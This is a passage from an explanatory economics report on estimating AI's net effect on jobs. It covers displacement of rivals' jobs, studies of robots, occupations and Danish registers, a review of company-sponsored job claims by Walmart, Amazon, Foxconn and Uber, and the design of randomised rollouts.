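Subtracting the rivals' 150 jobs now gives a net loss of 50, where the first calculation gave a net gain of 50.

In general, if AI changes employment by a percent at adopters and by r percent at the comparison firms, a difference-in-differences estimates a − r. If adopters employ a share p of the two groups' workers, the total change is

pa + (1 − p)r = r + p(a − r).

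The comparison gives a − r, but the total also depends on r, which economists call the "missing intercept". For firms A and B, a is +12 percent and r is −40 percent. Attributing the whole 52-point gap to AI would imply that it added 520 jobs at A, more than four times A's real gain. Since A started with half the jobs, the total change is −40 + 0.5 × 52 = −14 percent, a loss of 280 jobs.

Comparing an adopter with similar firms, in the same trade and the same city, reduces selection bias, but those firms are also the most likely to compete with it. Kharazian and colleagues sensibly adjusted for sector when they estimated the 10 percent gain at Ramp's heavy spenders, but some of the later adopters they used for comparison may have been losing customers to those heavy spenders.

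Adopters can take staff from rivals as well as customers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, warn that adopters might expand by poaching workers from competitors that have not adopted, which would make AI's effect on jobs look too favourable. A checker can repeat the comparison against firms in the same trade that serve a different region. If the gain shrinks, part of it was probably displacement of jobs from rivals. If a deployment is still being planned, its organisers can measure displacement directly by varying how many firms in each area get the tool.

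### Robots in French factories

Economists have measured rivals' losses more directly for industrial robots than for AI. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) used customs records, tax files, a government survey and a list of robot suppliers' clients to find French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The 598 buyers they found were about 1 percent of the 55,390 firms in the sample but accounted for 20 percent of employment.

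Total hours worked at the firms that bought robots grew by 10.9 percent more over the five years than at comparable firms in the same industry. Giving larger firms more weight, which is better for estimating totals, lowers this to 5.4 percent. A robot maker could quote either figure as evidence that robots create jobs.

Acemoglu and colleagues then measured how much each firm competed with robot users. For each industry a firm sells in, they multiplied the industry's share of the firm's sales by the share of the industry's sales held by other firms with robots, then added up the results. For example, a firm might make 70 percent of its sales in an industry where other firms with robots hold 40 percent of the market, and 30 percent in one where they hold 10 percent. Its exposure is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 percent. Firms in the same main industry differ in exposure because they sell different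 mixes of products. For every 10 points of extra exposure, a firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent.

The total for the industry combines the two effects:

| | Share | Estimated effect | Change in industry employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot users' own growth | 0.20 | +3.5% | +0.7% |
| Losses at competitors | 0.156 | −25% | −3.9% |
| Total | | | −3.2% |

The second share is smaller than the first because a robot user doesn't compete with itself. The −25 percent is the effect of all competitors having robots rather than none. The estimate of robot users' own growth falls from 5.4 to 3.5 percent when it accounts for competitors' robots, so about a third of the original gain came from comparing robot users with firms that were losing business to them.

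The job losses at competitors are better established than the overall loss. A rough 95 percent interval for the total runs from −6.6 to +0.2 percent, if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Acemoglu and colleagues reported a 1.6 percent fall in an earlier draft. When they compared whole industries, a 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption went with employment falls of 1.4 to 2.9 percent, none significant at the 5 percent level. The study also has no instrumental variable for robot adoption, so the firms that adopted robots may have grown anyway. It leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods create in other industries, so it covers only the first two parts of the net figure.

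Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, also studied French manufacturing, covering a wider range of machinery from 1995 to 2017, but found that automation raises industry employment. As an instrument for automation, they used productivity gains at foreign machine makers, which mattered most to the French firms that already bought from them. When a firm increased its automation by 10 percent, its employment rose by about 3.7 percent and its competitors' employment fell. Across a whole industry, 10 percent more automation still raised employment by about 9.3 percent.

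Aghion and colleagues explain the industry gains by arguing that many of the losing rivals were abroad. Investment in modern machinery raised industry employment only where firms faced serious import competition. In sheltered industries, French firms mostly took customers from each other, and the effect on employment was not significant. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why the industry effect is more than twice the firm effect, when losses at French competitors should make it smaller. New firms account for part of the difference, since the industry figure falls to about 5.9 percent when only existing firms are counted.

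Both studies find that competitors lose jobs, but their results differ on whether employment in the industry falls. Different machinery and methods may explain some of this, but where the competitors are matters for any claim about jobs created by AI. If an American software firm uses AI to win contracts from a firm in India, US employment can rise while world employment falls. A hairdresser competes with salons a few streets away, so the jobs gained and lost are in the same town.

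### Comparing occupations

Another way to look beyond adopting firms is to follow whole occupations, whoever employs the workers. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses monthly ADP payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

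The August 2026 update finds no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap came from reduced hiring rather than more departures.

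Multiplying 19 percent by the number of young people in exposed jobs would not give the number of jobs lost to AI, even if AI caused the whole gap, because the gap also widens when jobs shift to less exposed occupations. About 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample started in the more exposed occupations. If AI destroyed no jobs overall but six of those 57 positions went to less exposed occupations, exposed employment would fall from 57 to 51 and the rest would rise from 43 to 49. The gap would be 21 percent, with no change in total employment. In the ADP data, exposed jobs fell by about six per 100 workers and the others rose by about four, so young workers' employment fell by about 2 percent overall. The gap doesn't measure how many of those four extra jobs exist because AI closed off exposed ones.

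There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive:

- Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 to 9 points. Education could be a separate cause, or it could be how AI does its damage, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.
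- Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. Their relative employment has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020, but 13 of those points only undid the boom. The other 17 came after it had returned to its pre-pandemic level, which is harder to dismiss.
- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau household survey, where it could be chance.

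The ADP sample also follows a fixed set of surviving firms, so it leaves out jobs at start-ups founded since 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients are mostly larger employers.

Government records support the finding about young workers. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) compared industries within states and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest-rate changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Unlike the studies of adopters, this comparison covers all firms in an industry within a state, so one firm's gains offset another's losses. It still misses young people who found work in a different industry.

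Comparisons inside firms are even less suited to estimating total national employment. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, found that early-career employment fell more in exposed occupations at large firms in both the United States and the European Union. Their method removes each firm's overall growth, so a firm that doubled its staff would look the same as one that halved it if their mix of jobs changed in the same way.

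### What Danish registers can rule out

Occupation studies usually lack data on which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard collected this data by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linking the answers to official records of everyone's jobs, hours and pay. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots.

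After ChatGPT's release, total hours at those workplaces changed no differently from hours at the others, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent over the next two years. The result was the same where employers also provided their own chatbot and training. The first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent, so an article that quotes the 1 percent limit is based on that version.

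This is strong evidence against a claim that companies typically add 5 or 10 percent more staff after introducing chatbots. It is less useful for the invented firm, whose 200 jobs are exactly 2 percent of its staff. The data also end in December 2024, before many firms had deployed agents that could carry out whole tasks. Encouraging chatbot use is also a milder step than the heavy spending in Ramp's study.

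In the Danish records, employment of young workers fell in several exposed occupations, as it did in the United States. But even the largest fall consistent with the data at chatbot-friendly workplaces would explain only 0.14 points of a 0.6-point drop in young workers' share of jobs, or less than a quarter.

A zero gap between adopters and others doesn't by itself mean that AI had no effect, because r is still missing. If every employer froze hiring because managers expected AI to do the work soon, adopters and non-adopters would shrink together and the gap would stay at zero. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that adopters can affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes, and neither did. That argument addresses the effects of adoption, but not a freeze caused by expectations alone. A better check is the 11 occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings, which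 held steady at 20 percent throughout. A freeze specific to exposed jobs should have reduced that share.

### Industries and the national total

If AI reshapes work, its effects should be larger in industries that use more of it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, tested one version of this idea. Gan separated work that produces a first draft, such as writing code, from work that judges whether a draft is right, then compared the same occupation across 198 American industries to see whether jobs heavy in first-draft work shrank more where firms already employed AI specialists in 2016. Gan found no such pattern between 2022 and 2025, with an estimate of −0.07 percent a year and a standard error of 0.13.

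A coarser comparison of 19 sectors did find a statistically significant pattern for 2022 to 2025. However, the estimate for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, was about as large but too imprecise to be significant. The later pattern also disappeared when Gan accounted for how much specialised software each sector used. The comparison of 198 industries is still weak evidence of no effect, because the measure of AI staffing was zero in 158 of them.

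Neither test can show whether AI-using industries gained or lost jobs overall. Gan's equation removes each industry's total growth to isolate changes in its mix of occupations. If AI had doubled employment in every banking occupation, the estimate would not have changed. The study therefore can't support a claim that AI has expanded or shrunk an industry.

Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. By its estimate, AI added about 9,000 jobs a month where it helps workers, which implies that it cut about 25,000 a month where it replaces them. The net loss is about 192,000 jobs a year, or 48,000 a quarter. That is too small to see directly in national statistics, because private employers add and shed several million jobs each quarter.

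The estimate relies on scores for how exposed each occupation is, so it probably shares the problems of the occupation studies. Goldman Sachs warns that the estimate doesn't fully count hiring to build data centres or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. It therefore covers little of the last two parts of the net figure, and the true loss is probably smaller.

The Economist's estimate of a million AI jobs is biased in the other direction, because it counts data-centre suppliers but not the effect on rival firms. It includes 320,000 extra jobs in construction and equipment since 2023, or roughly 107,000 a year. Subtracting these from Goldman's estimated loss of 192,000 a year leaves a loss of about 85,000 a year. This figure is rough because some of those workers would have had other jobs, Goldman may already count a few of them, and nobody has a good figure for new spending.

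Other national evidence also suggests a small effect. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But unemployment rates miss people who have stopped looking for work or settled for a worse job. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut routine clerical jobs more, while smaller companies expected to add more technical jobs.

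### Choosing the area, industry and horizon

The area should be the one the claim names, unless the company's main rivals are outside it. A county that paid for a deployment may reasonably count only its own jobs, but a national government that helped to pay should subtract losses in other counties. In *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), also by Aghion and colleagues, French commuting areas that invested more in modern machinery gained jobs and pay, but a comparison of areas can't show how many of those jobs came at the expense of other areas. A larger area includes more of the rivals but adds noise.

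The industry should include every business that competes for the same customers, even if official statistics classify it differently. An AI tax service competes with accountants, software publishers and people who do their own taxes. If the claim is about jobs in a whole area, the count needs to include every industry, as with Wiltshire's Walmart counties.

The check should cover enough time for rivals to react. A company can hire within months, while a competitor losing customers may take years to close. Basker found that half of a new Walmart's job gain disappeared within five years. Counting jobs at one year and again at five would show such a loss, provided the checker sets both dates before seeing the results. Waiting longer exposes the count to more unrelated changes, such as recessions. Over a decade or more, a country's total employment depends mainly on how many people want to work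 and how well the government and central bank manage demand, so a claim about net national jobs is very hard to tie to one technology.

| Design | What it measures | A claim it could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters against similar firms | Adopters' change minus the comparison firms' change | "Our customers grew faster because they bought AI" |
| Exposure to rivals' technology, as in the French robot study | Adopters' and rivals' changes within an industry | "Adopters grew without costing their competitors any jobs" |
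| Occupations by AI exposure | Gaps between groups of workers | "Young people are being hired into exposed jobs as fast as into others" |
| Workplace surveys linked to national registers | The typical adopter's change, compared with other workplaces | "Companies that introduce chatbots usually add 5 percent more staff" |
| Whole industries or local areas | Total employment, including losses at rivals inside the boundary | "AI brought this county 2,000 extra jobs" |
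| Economy-wide estimates | A national total, with some parts missing | "AI is adding millions of American jobs a year" |

The fifth design needs comparable industries or areas that adopted less AI, and the claimed gain has to be large compared with ordinary ups and downs. None of the designs can test a single company's claim to have added a few hundred jobs to the national economy. To test a claim that small, a checker has to use the company's own sales and payroll records, as with the invented firm, and publish the answer together with the assumption about how many customers the company took from rivals.

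## Which company-sponsored job claims have held up, and why

Companies control the sales and payroll records needed to check claims about their effects on jobs. Much of the evidence therefore comes from sponsored studies, meaning those that a company with an interest in the result paid for, wrote or controlled. Several of the claims in these studies are now old enough for independent researchers to have tested them.

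### Walmart's 210,000 jobs

In 2005 Walmart hired the consultancy Global Insight to measure its effect on the American economy. Global Insight concluded that Walmart had generated 210,000 jobs by 2004, raising US employment 0.15 percent above what it would have been without the company, according to The Wise Marketer's *Wal-Mart has marked effect on retail prices* (2005). This claim is better than most company claims because it is a net figure for a stated area and date, based on a comparison with employment without Walmart.

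Global Insight estimated the counterfactual with its own models of the economy. It concluded that Walmart's efficiency had lowered consumer prices by 3.1 percent and wages by 2.2 percent, so households had 0.9 percent more real income.

Bernstein and Bivens (2006), in *The Wal-Mart Debate*, found that the price figures contradict each other. Both worked at the time for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank that gets part of its money from labour unions. Global Insight estimated that Walmart had cut the price of goods by 4.2 percent, but goods make up only 40 percent of the consumer price index. If Walmart had no effect on the price of services, overall prices fell by 0.4 × 4.2 = 1.7 percent, not 3.1. To reach 3.1, the price of services must have fallen too, by

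(3.1 − 0.4 × 4.2) ÷ 0.6 = 2.4 percent.

Service prices may have fallen somewhat, since lower wages make services cheaper to provide. But the services in the index are mostly things like rent, utilities and medical care, and their prices would have had to fall by more than wages did. If prices fell by only 1.7 percent and wages by 2.2 percent, households lost about 0.5 percent of their real income instead of gaining 0.9 percent.

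Bernstein and Bivens drew this criticism from a longer working paper, *Wrestling with Wal-Mart* (Bernstein, Bivens and Dube, 2006). The criticism is about prices and not directly about jobs, but the 210,000 figure probably depends on the price estimate, since Global Insight attributed 6,300 extra jobs in the Dallas–Fort Worth area partly to shoppers' savings.

Global Insight also compared counties. It estimated that a new store added 137 retail jobs at first and 97 in the long run. The long-run figure is almost twice Basker's 50, while Neumark and colleagues estimated a loss of about 150. Ellis (2005), in *Studies Highlight Wal-Mart's Impact*, reports that Global Insight's analysis also found a loss of 30 manufacturing jobs per store. Like Basker's placebo test on factory jobs, that result suggests the comparison was measuring something besides Walmart's effect.

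The study's test for whether Walmart had favoured growing places was its weakest part. Global Insight compared past growth in all the counties that got a store with past growth in all those that didn't, and found no sign of favouritism. Such a test can miss it. Suppose that Walmart has reached 100 counties and opens stores in 30 of them, where retail jobs had been growing by 3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent in the other 70. In another 100 counties, too far away for Walmart to consider yet, retail jobs had been growing by 4 percent. Average growth in the 170 counties without stores would be about 2.8 percent, so the test would show little difference even though Walmart had chosen the faster-growing counties within its reach.

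| Counties without a new store | Their average growth | Apparent selection |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 70 that Walmart could have chosen | 1.0% | 2.0 points |
| All 170 | 2.8% | 0.2 points |

Walmart picked the fastest-growing places within its reach, but this barely shows in a nationwide comparison. Neumark and colleagues found this selection in the early 1980s, while the sponsored Global Insight study did not. Both measured past growth over the same five-year window, so the difference is probably due to the narrower set of counties that Neumark and colleagues used.

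### The conference that Walmart paid for

Walmart released the study in November 2005 at a conference it sponsored in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Wal-Mart Seeks Unbiased Research -- and Gets It* reports that the company had Global Insight run the conference, and that Global Insight promised to select papers for academic rigour alone. Several papers had findings unfavourable to Walmart. One estimated that each Walmart worker cost the average state almost $900 a year in public health insurance, and another found that Supercenters mostly took sales from existing shops.

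The paper by Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella drew the most attention. In a draft, they estimated that Walmart stores reduced retail employment by 2 to 4 percent, but they also found some evidence that the stores raised total employment by about 2 percent. A Cato Institute commentator fairly criticized reporters for ignoring the second result. However, the published article estimates only the effect on retail employment, so neither side can rely much on that result.

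The commentary also argued, wrongly, that Walmart was too small to move employment in a county because it had only 0.8 percent of American jobs. A typical store employed 360 people, and the median county had about 1,100 retail jobs.

Walmart had supplied the critics, Neumark and colleagues, with the locations and opening dates of its stores. In their 2005 draft, they thank the company for the data and state that it gave no money and had no say over the research, so the study was not sponsored by the usual definition. But they could not share the data, and anyone who wanted it had to ask Walmart.

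Global Insight received far more data than outside researchers did. According to Planetizen's *The Wal-Mart Conference*, it had sales, employment and wages at Walmart's stores going back to the mid-1980s, along with the company's purchases from suppliers in 2004. Neumark and colleagues had to take the average store's workforce from Basker's work, and often didn't know when a discount store had become a Supercenter. Store-level headcounts might have resolved their strangest result, that a store with 360 staff raised employment in its own branch of retail by only 18. A company that gives its consultant payroll data and everyone else only a list of addresses limits the questions outsiders can answer.

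Basker was more open and gave her data set and code to Neumark's team, who used them while arguing that her method was unsound. Dube and colleagues also used her store data. Much of what economists know about where the two instruments fail comes from researchers studying the same store openings with different methods.

### Amazon's warehouses and the jobs around them

Amazon's claims about its fulfilment centres, the warehouses from which it ships orders, were disputed in a similar way, with a better result for the company. In 2018 the Economic Policy Institute tested whether these warehouses raise employment in their counties. Its sample was 54 centres that opened in 34 counties between 2001 and 2015, according to Gant News. Within two years, warehouse employment had risen by about 30 percent, but total employment had not.

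Amazon replied with two figures, and the Economic Policy Institute's *EPI responds to Amazon’s claims that their fulfillment centers raise local employment* disputes both. Amazon said unemployment had fallen by an average of 4.8 percentage points in counties where it invested, but the national rate fell by 4.7 points between 2010 and 2016, a difference of only 0.1 points. Amazon also said its investments had created 200,000 jobs outside the company. The institute suspected that this figure came from an input-output model, which predicts job gains whenever a company spends money in a county.

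The institute's own finding of "no increase" was less conclusive than it sounded. A warehouse employs between a few hundred and a few thousand people, and a gain of that size is hard to detect among the usual changes in a large county's employment. Other employers may have cut jobs, or the method may have been unable to detect the increase.

Amazon later published a more serious analysis, in which its economists used synthetic controls and other methods to compare counties that had Amazon facilities with similar counties that had none. They found that the ratio of employment to population rose by 1.7 percent. They also calculated a multiplier of 1.9, or nine further jobs for every ten at Amazon. The company's forecast for its Louisiana data centres implies 32 further jobs for every ten. Data centres and warehouses are different businesses, but the gap between the two figures is a good reason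 to doubt the forecast.

The company's announcement goes beyond the study in one place. It says that Amazon directly created over 4,000 jobs in Licking County, Ohio, and that other local employers created 3,600 more as a result. The second number is exactly nine tenths of 4,000, so it looks like the average multiplier applied to the county, not a count of jobs created there.

An independent study broadly agrees with Amazon's economists. *The Local Economic Impacts of Amazon* (Cunningham, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Minnesota, applied Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator to the dates on which Amazon first entered each large metropolitan area between 2010 and 2019. It found that entry raised the employment rate by 1.0 percentage point and average wages by 0.7 percent. Cunningham reports that a paper by Pathania and Netessine, who were affiliated with Amazon, found a rise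 in the employment rate of 0.2 to 0.9 points. That paper appears to be a version of the same company study. If about half of a county's residents have jobs, the 1.7 percent increase in Amazon's announcement equals roughly 0.85 points, near the top of that range.

The disagreement with the Economic Policy Institute may be mostly about scale. The institute's sample had fewer than two centres per county, whereas Amazon's network grew from 17 warehouses in 2010 to more than 1,200 in over 150 metropolitan areas by 2021, an average of about eight in each. In an area with a million working-age adults, one percentage point is 10,000 jobs. Eight warehouses and their suppliers could plausibly support that many, but one or two could not.

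Amazon's economists and Cunningham both relied on when and where Amazon arrived, so their estimates are too high if it moved first into places that were about to grow. Pathania and Netessine got similar results, which is some reassurance because, as Cunningham notes, they could use internal data to correct for how Amazon picks sites. The local gains also can't be added together to give a national one. Cunningham found that employment shifted from retail and wholesale towards warehousing, and cites research in which pay fell by 2.4 percent for retail workers near a new centre. An area's total allows for losses like these within its borders, but not for losses at shops elsewhere whose customers switched to Amazon's website.

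### Pledges and headcounts

Companies' claims about their own workforces have a mixed record. In 2017, Amazon pledged to add more than 100,000 full-time jobs by the middle of 2018 (The American Prospect, 2018). The pledge had a number and a deadline, so anyone could check it by comparing Amazon's US headcount at the time of the pledge and at the deadline. They would have to subtract the nearly 90,000 people who worked for Whole Foods Market, the grocery chain Amazon bought in August 2017.

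Over a longer period, Amazon's headcount claim is right as a count of gross jobs. The company's announcement about its warehouse study credits it with creating over a million American jobs. According to figures Cunningham takes from a workforce report that large employers must file with the federal government, Amazon had 74,000 US workers in 2009 and 1.1 million by October 2022.

BMW's job forecast for its South Carolina factory was too low. When the company chose the site in 1992, it expected to employ about 2,000 people there, and the factory now has around 11,000. However, Patrick found that the official story about the runner-up site was unreliable, so the project's counterfactual did not hold up.

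Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, did not create as many jobs as it promised. In 2017 it promised 13,000 jobs at a display-panel factory in Wisconsin, and the state offered about $3 billion in incentives. A study that Foxconn commissioned from the accountancy firm EY forecast at least 22,000 further jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Foxconn then scaled back its plans for the factory. At the end of 2019 the state counted 281 eligible employees, fewer than the 520 the contract required for that year, and refused to pay the tax credits. In 2021 the two sides signed a new contract for 1,454 jobs and up to $80 million in credits.

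EY's forecast of 22,000 further jobs would have failed even with a sound multiplier, because it depended entirely on 13,000 direct jobs, a figure that came from a business plan. At EY's ratio of 1.7 further jobs for each direct one, 281 employees would support only about 475 jobs elsewhere.

Wisconsin's contract defined an eligible employee, set a minimum number for each year and made payment depend on the state's own count, a method that a checker can copy. Those terms let the state keep most of the $3 billion, although local governments had already spent heavily on land and roads.

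### Uber's drivers

Uber gave its records to a respected outside economist, Alan Krueger of Princeton, who wrote *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners in the United States* (2015) with Jonathan Hall, an Uber employee. Krueger was a paid consultant to Uber while they wrote the first draft, and they disclosed this in the paper. They found that the number of active drivers in the United States had grown from almost none in mid-2012 to more than 160,000 at the end of 2014.

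The count of 160,000 active drivers came from the company's trip records and has held up, but it is far from a count of full-time jobs, as was clear in the paper. Drivers counted as active if they made at least four trips in a month. About half drove 15 hours a week or less, and most had another job when they started.

Later research with public data also found growth in driving work. *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), by Berger, Chen and Frey, compared American cities before and after Uber arrived. The number of self-employed drivers rose by about half, and employment at traditional taxi firms did not fall. But the hourly earnings of taxi drivers on a payroll fell by about 10 percent. Uber's arrival seems to have added driving work while lowering established drivers' earnings, and a count of drivers can't show that drop.

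The paper's comparison of pay was weaker. Hall and Krueger set Uber drivers' hourly receipts against the wages of taxi drivers and chauffeurs, but Uber drivers paid for their own fuel, repairs and wear on the car. They acknowledged this difference, but many news reports left it out.

| Claim | Basis | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart: 210,000 net US jobs | Consultancy's economic model, paid for by Walmart | Price estimates conflict; independent estimates for retail run from +50 to −150 jobs per store | Unsupported |
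| Amazon: 200,000 jobs outside the company | Probably an input-output model | No total gain found in early warehouse counties | Unsupported |
| Amazon: nine further local jobs for every ten of its own | Comparison of counties by company economists | Independent study finds a similar rise in local employment | Held up locally |
| Amazon: over a million US jobs | Its own headcount | Federal filing shows 1.1 million in 2022 | Held up as gross jobs |
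| Foxconn: 13,000 jobs in Wisconsin | Business plan, with a commissioned forecast of further jobs | 281 eligible employees at the end of 2019 | Failed |
| Uber: 160,000 active drivers | Trip records, analysed with a paid outside economist | Public data show a large rise in self-employed drivers | Held up as a count of drivers |

These six claims are not a random sample. Economists and journalists tend to recheck claims that are famous or disputed, so forecasts that came true without attracting much attention are probably missing.

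### Does sponsorship shift results?

The best numbers on sponsorship come from medicine, where many trials test similar things. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled reviews that compared drug and device trials by who paid for them. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They were not generally worse on the usual measures of quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they had received. Much of the difference may come from design choices, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose.

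Economics has less evidence, and the closest parallel to a company studying its own hiring is a central bank studying its own policy. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper by central bank researchers that estimated the effect on output found a statistically significant one, compared with half of the papers by academics. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects also went on to have better careers. But the comparison doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, and the central bank researchers may have known more about the policy.

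Data access is harder to study, because a refused request or an abandoned paper leaves no published record. The effect of holding results back can at least be calculated. Suppose a company's technology has no effect on jobs, and its economists run many sound studies, each with a standard error of σ. If the company releases only the studies with a positive estimate, the average published effect is

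σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

With a standard error of 3 percentage points, readers would see an average gain of 2.4 percent, even if every published paper were honest and competently done.

### Ramp, GitHub and OpenAI

The same questions apply to the two AI studies that disagree most. Ramp's economists wrote the one that found 10 percent more staff at companies that spend heavily on AI, using Ramp's payment records. Ramp sells company cards and expense-management software. It doesn't depend on AI being good for jobs, but it gains from attention and from customers who want to track their AI spending.

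The paper measures a narrow outcome, headcount at named kinds of firm, and explicitly compares adopters with later adopters. Ramp's public letter is looser. In it, Ramp discloses that adopters were already growing faster than other firms, then advises young people to choose the employer that uses AI. Ramp also tells owners who have seen no gains from AI to "keep at it", because the benefits require a minimum level of spending and time to learn. No result could prove that advice wrong, because any firm that doesn't grow can be said to have spent too little or not waited long enough.

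Two facts count in Ramp's favour. The company had already published Stevens's finding that firms were replacing freelancers with AI, so it doesn't release only good news. In the letter, it also commits to updating the estimates as more data arrive, even if the 10 percent figure shrinks.

The Copilot study has a closer tie to the product. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that Raymond had support from a Microsoft Research fellowship. Even so, they report that Copilot reduced technical hiring, a finding that is more credible because Microsoft has a reason to dislike it.

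It is less clear how much Microsoft should dislike this finding. It is awkward in front of lawmakers who worry about young programmers, but a finance director might read it as evidence that the product saves money. A sponsor that sells labour-saving software can gain from a study that finds either lost jobs or new ones. The unflattering result is therefore some reassurance about the authors' independence, but it doesn't replace checking their margin of error, which is wide enough to include no effect.

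Raymond and Dillon state that their paper does not necessarily represent the official views of Microsoft Research. This standard disclaimer about opinions doesn't show whether the company could have stopped the paper, which a checker needs to know.

Both studies used workforce data from Revelio Labs, and Raymond and Dillon also thank Lisa Simon, one of Kharazian's co-authors, for help with it. The studies reached opposite results, so Revelio is unlikely to have steered either one.

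Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms, according to four people familiar with the matter. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, had written in a parting message to colleagues that its economics team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should also build solutions to the problems it raised, not only publish research about them. OpenAI disputed that its research had become less open and pointed to its expansion of the team under Aaron Chatterji.

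The report relies mostly on unnamed sources, and it is not evidence that any published OpenAI paper is wrong. But if unwelcome findings are less likely to be published, five favourable papers from one company are weaker evidence than five from separate teams with no stake in the results.

### Features of the claims that lasted

Most of the claims that held up were about a narrow outcome. The claims about Amazon's headcount and Uber's drivers were counts of people in existing records, and they did not cover what those people would otherwise have done. This also makes them of little use to a town or a government. A company that wants credit for a million jobs will usually have a true gross number, and the checker has to make sure it isn't later reported as a net one.

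A claim is more useful when it states its comparison, because it is then easier to disprove. Bernstein and Bivens found the problem in Global Insight's prices with one multiplication, because the study had published separate estimates for goods and for all items. Amazon published no method for its figure of 200,000, so the Economic Policy Institute had to guess how Amazon had reached it. Amazon named the county outcomes and the methods behind its later estimate of nine further jobs for every ten, and Cunningham's results could support that estimate.

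Data that others can use matters more than a reputable author. Krueger's standing didn't let anyone else rerun the analysis of Uber's trip records, whereas rival teams used Walmart's store opening dates to check each other's findings for years. AI companies can't publish customers' payment or licence records, but they could let outside researchers analyse them on a secure system, as statistical agencies do with tax and payroll files. Ramp could start more simply by releasing its monthly estimates by firm size, with the code.

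The company has to guarantee the researchers' freedom to publish in writing before the results are known. A reasonable agreement gives the company a fixed period, such as 30 days, to remove confidential information about its customers, but no power to change or block the findings. Walmart's agreement with Neumark's team met this standard. When a company cites a study of its own AI, a checker can ask to see the equivalent clause and ask which other studies the company has started but not released.

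## Measuring job effects in a deployment planned for the purpose

A guarantee of free publication and a good comparison group are both easy to get before a deployment and very hard to get afterwards. A company that hasn't yet introduced its AI can choose at random which sites get it first. Without AI, those early sites would on average have grown like the sites still waiting, so the waiting sites can serve as the comparison group. This removes selection bias, the main weakness of the studies of adopting firms.

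Raymond and Dillon relied on contract dates because they consider experiments that randomise AI across firms "generally infeasible". That is usually true of unconnected firms, but a bank with 400 branches can seldom train them all in the same month. It has to put them in some order anyway, and choosing that order at random takes almost no extra work. The same is true of a public funder with more applicants than money.

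### Who waits, and for how long

Randomising individual workers is the easiest design to arrange and the least useful for counting jobs. Suppose a support team of 40 gives AI to 20 members chosen at random, who then answer a quarter more calls, and the manager leaves the next five vacancies unfilled. Those vacancies belonged to the whole team, so comparing the two halves won't reveal the loss. Such a trial can show whether people with AI leave more often, but not whether the firm employs fewer people. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes a trial of this kind, in which a large technology firm gave AI tools to a random group of its sales and support staff and attrition was one of the outcomes.

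A better unit is the smallest one with its own staffing budget, which might be a team, a shop or a region. Larger units capture more of the effect, but a company has fewer of them, and sites in the same region tend to grow or shrink together. If a company randomly assigns whole regions of m sites, and ρ is the share of the variation in growth that a region's sites have in common, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many sites as it would if it assigned each site separately. With 20 sites per region and ρ = 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many.

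The company should sort the units into groups of similar size and past growth, then randomly choose which units in each group get the AI first. Otherwise, chance could put most of the fast-growing units in the first wave.

The comparison ends when the last site gets the tool, so the length of the wait limits how long the trial can measure the effect. A one-year wait looks like the minimum, because the effects in both the Copilot study and the study by Kharazian and colleagues took months to appear.

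### What to record, and who keeps it

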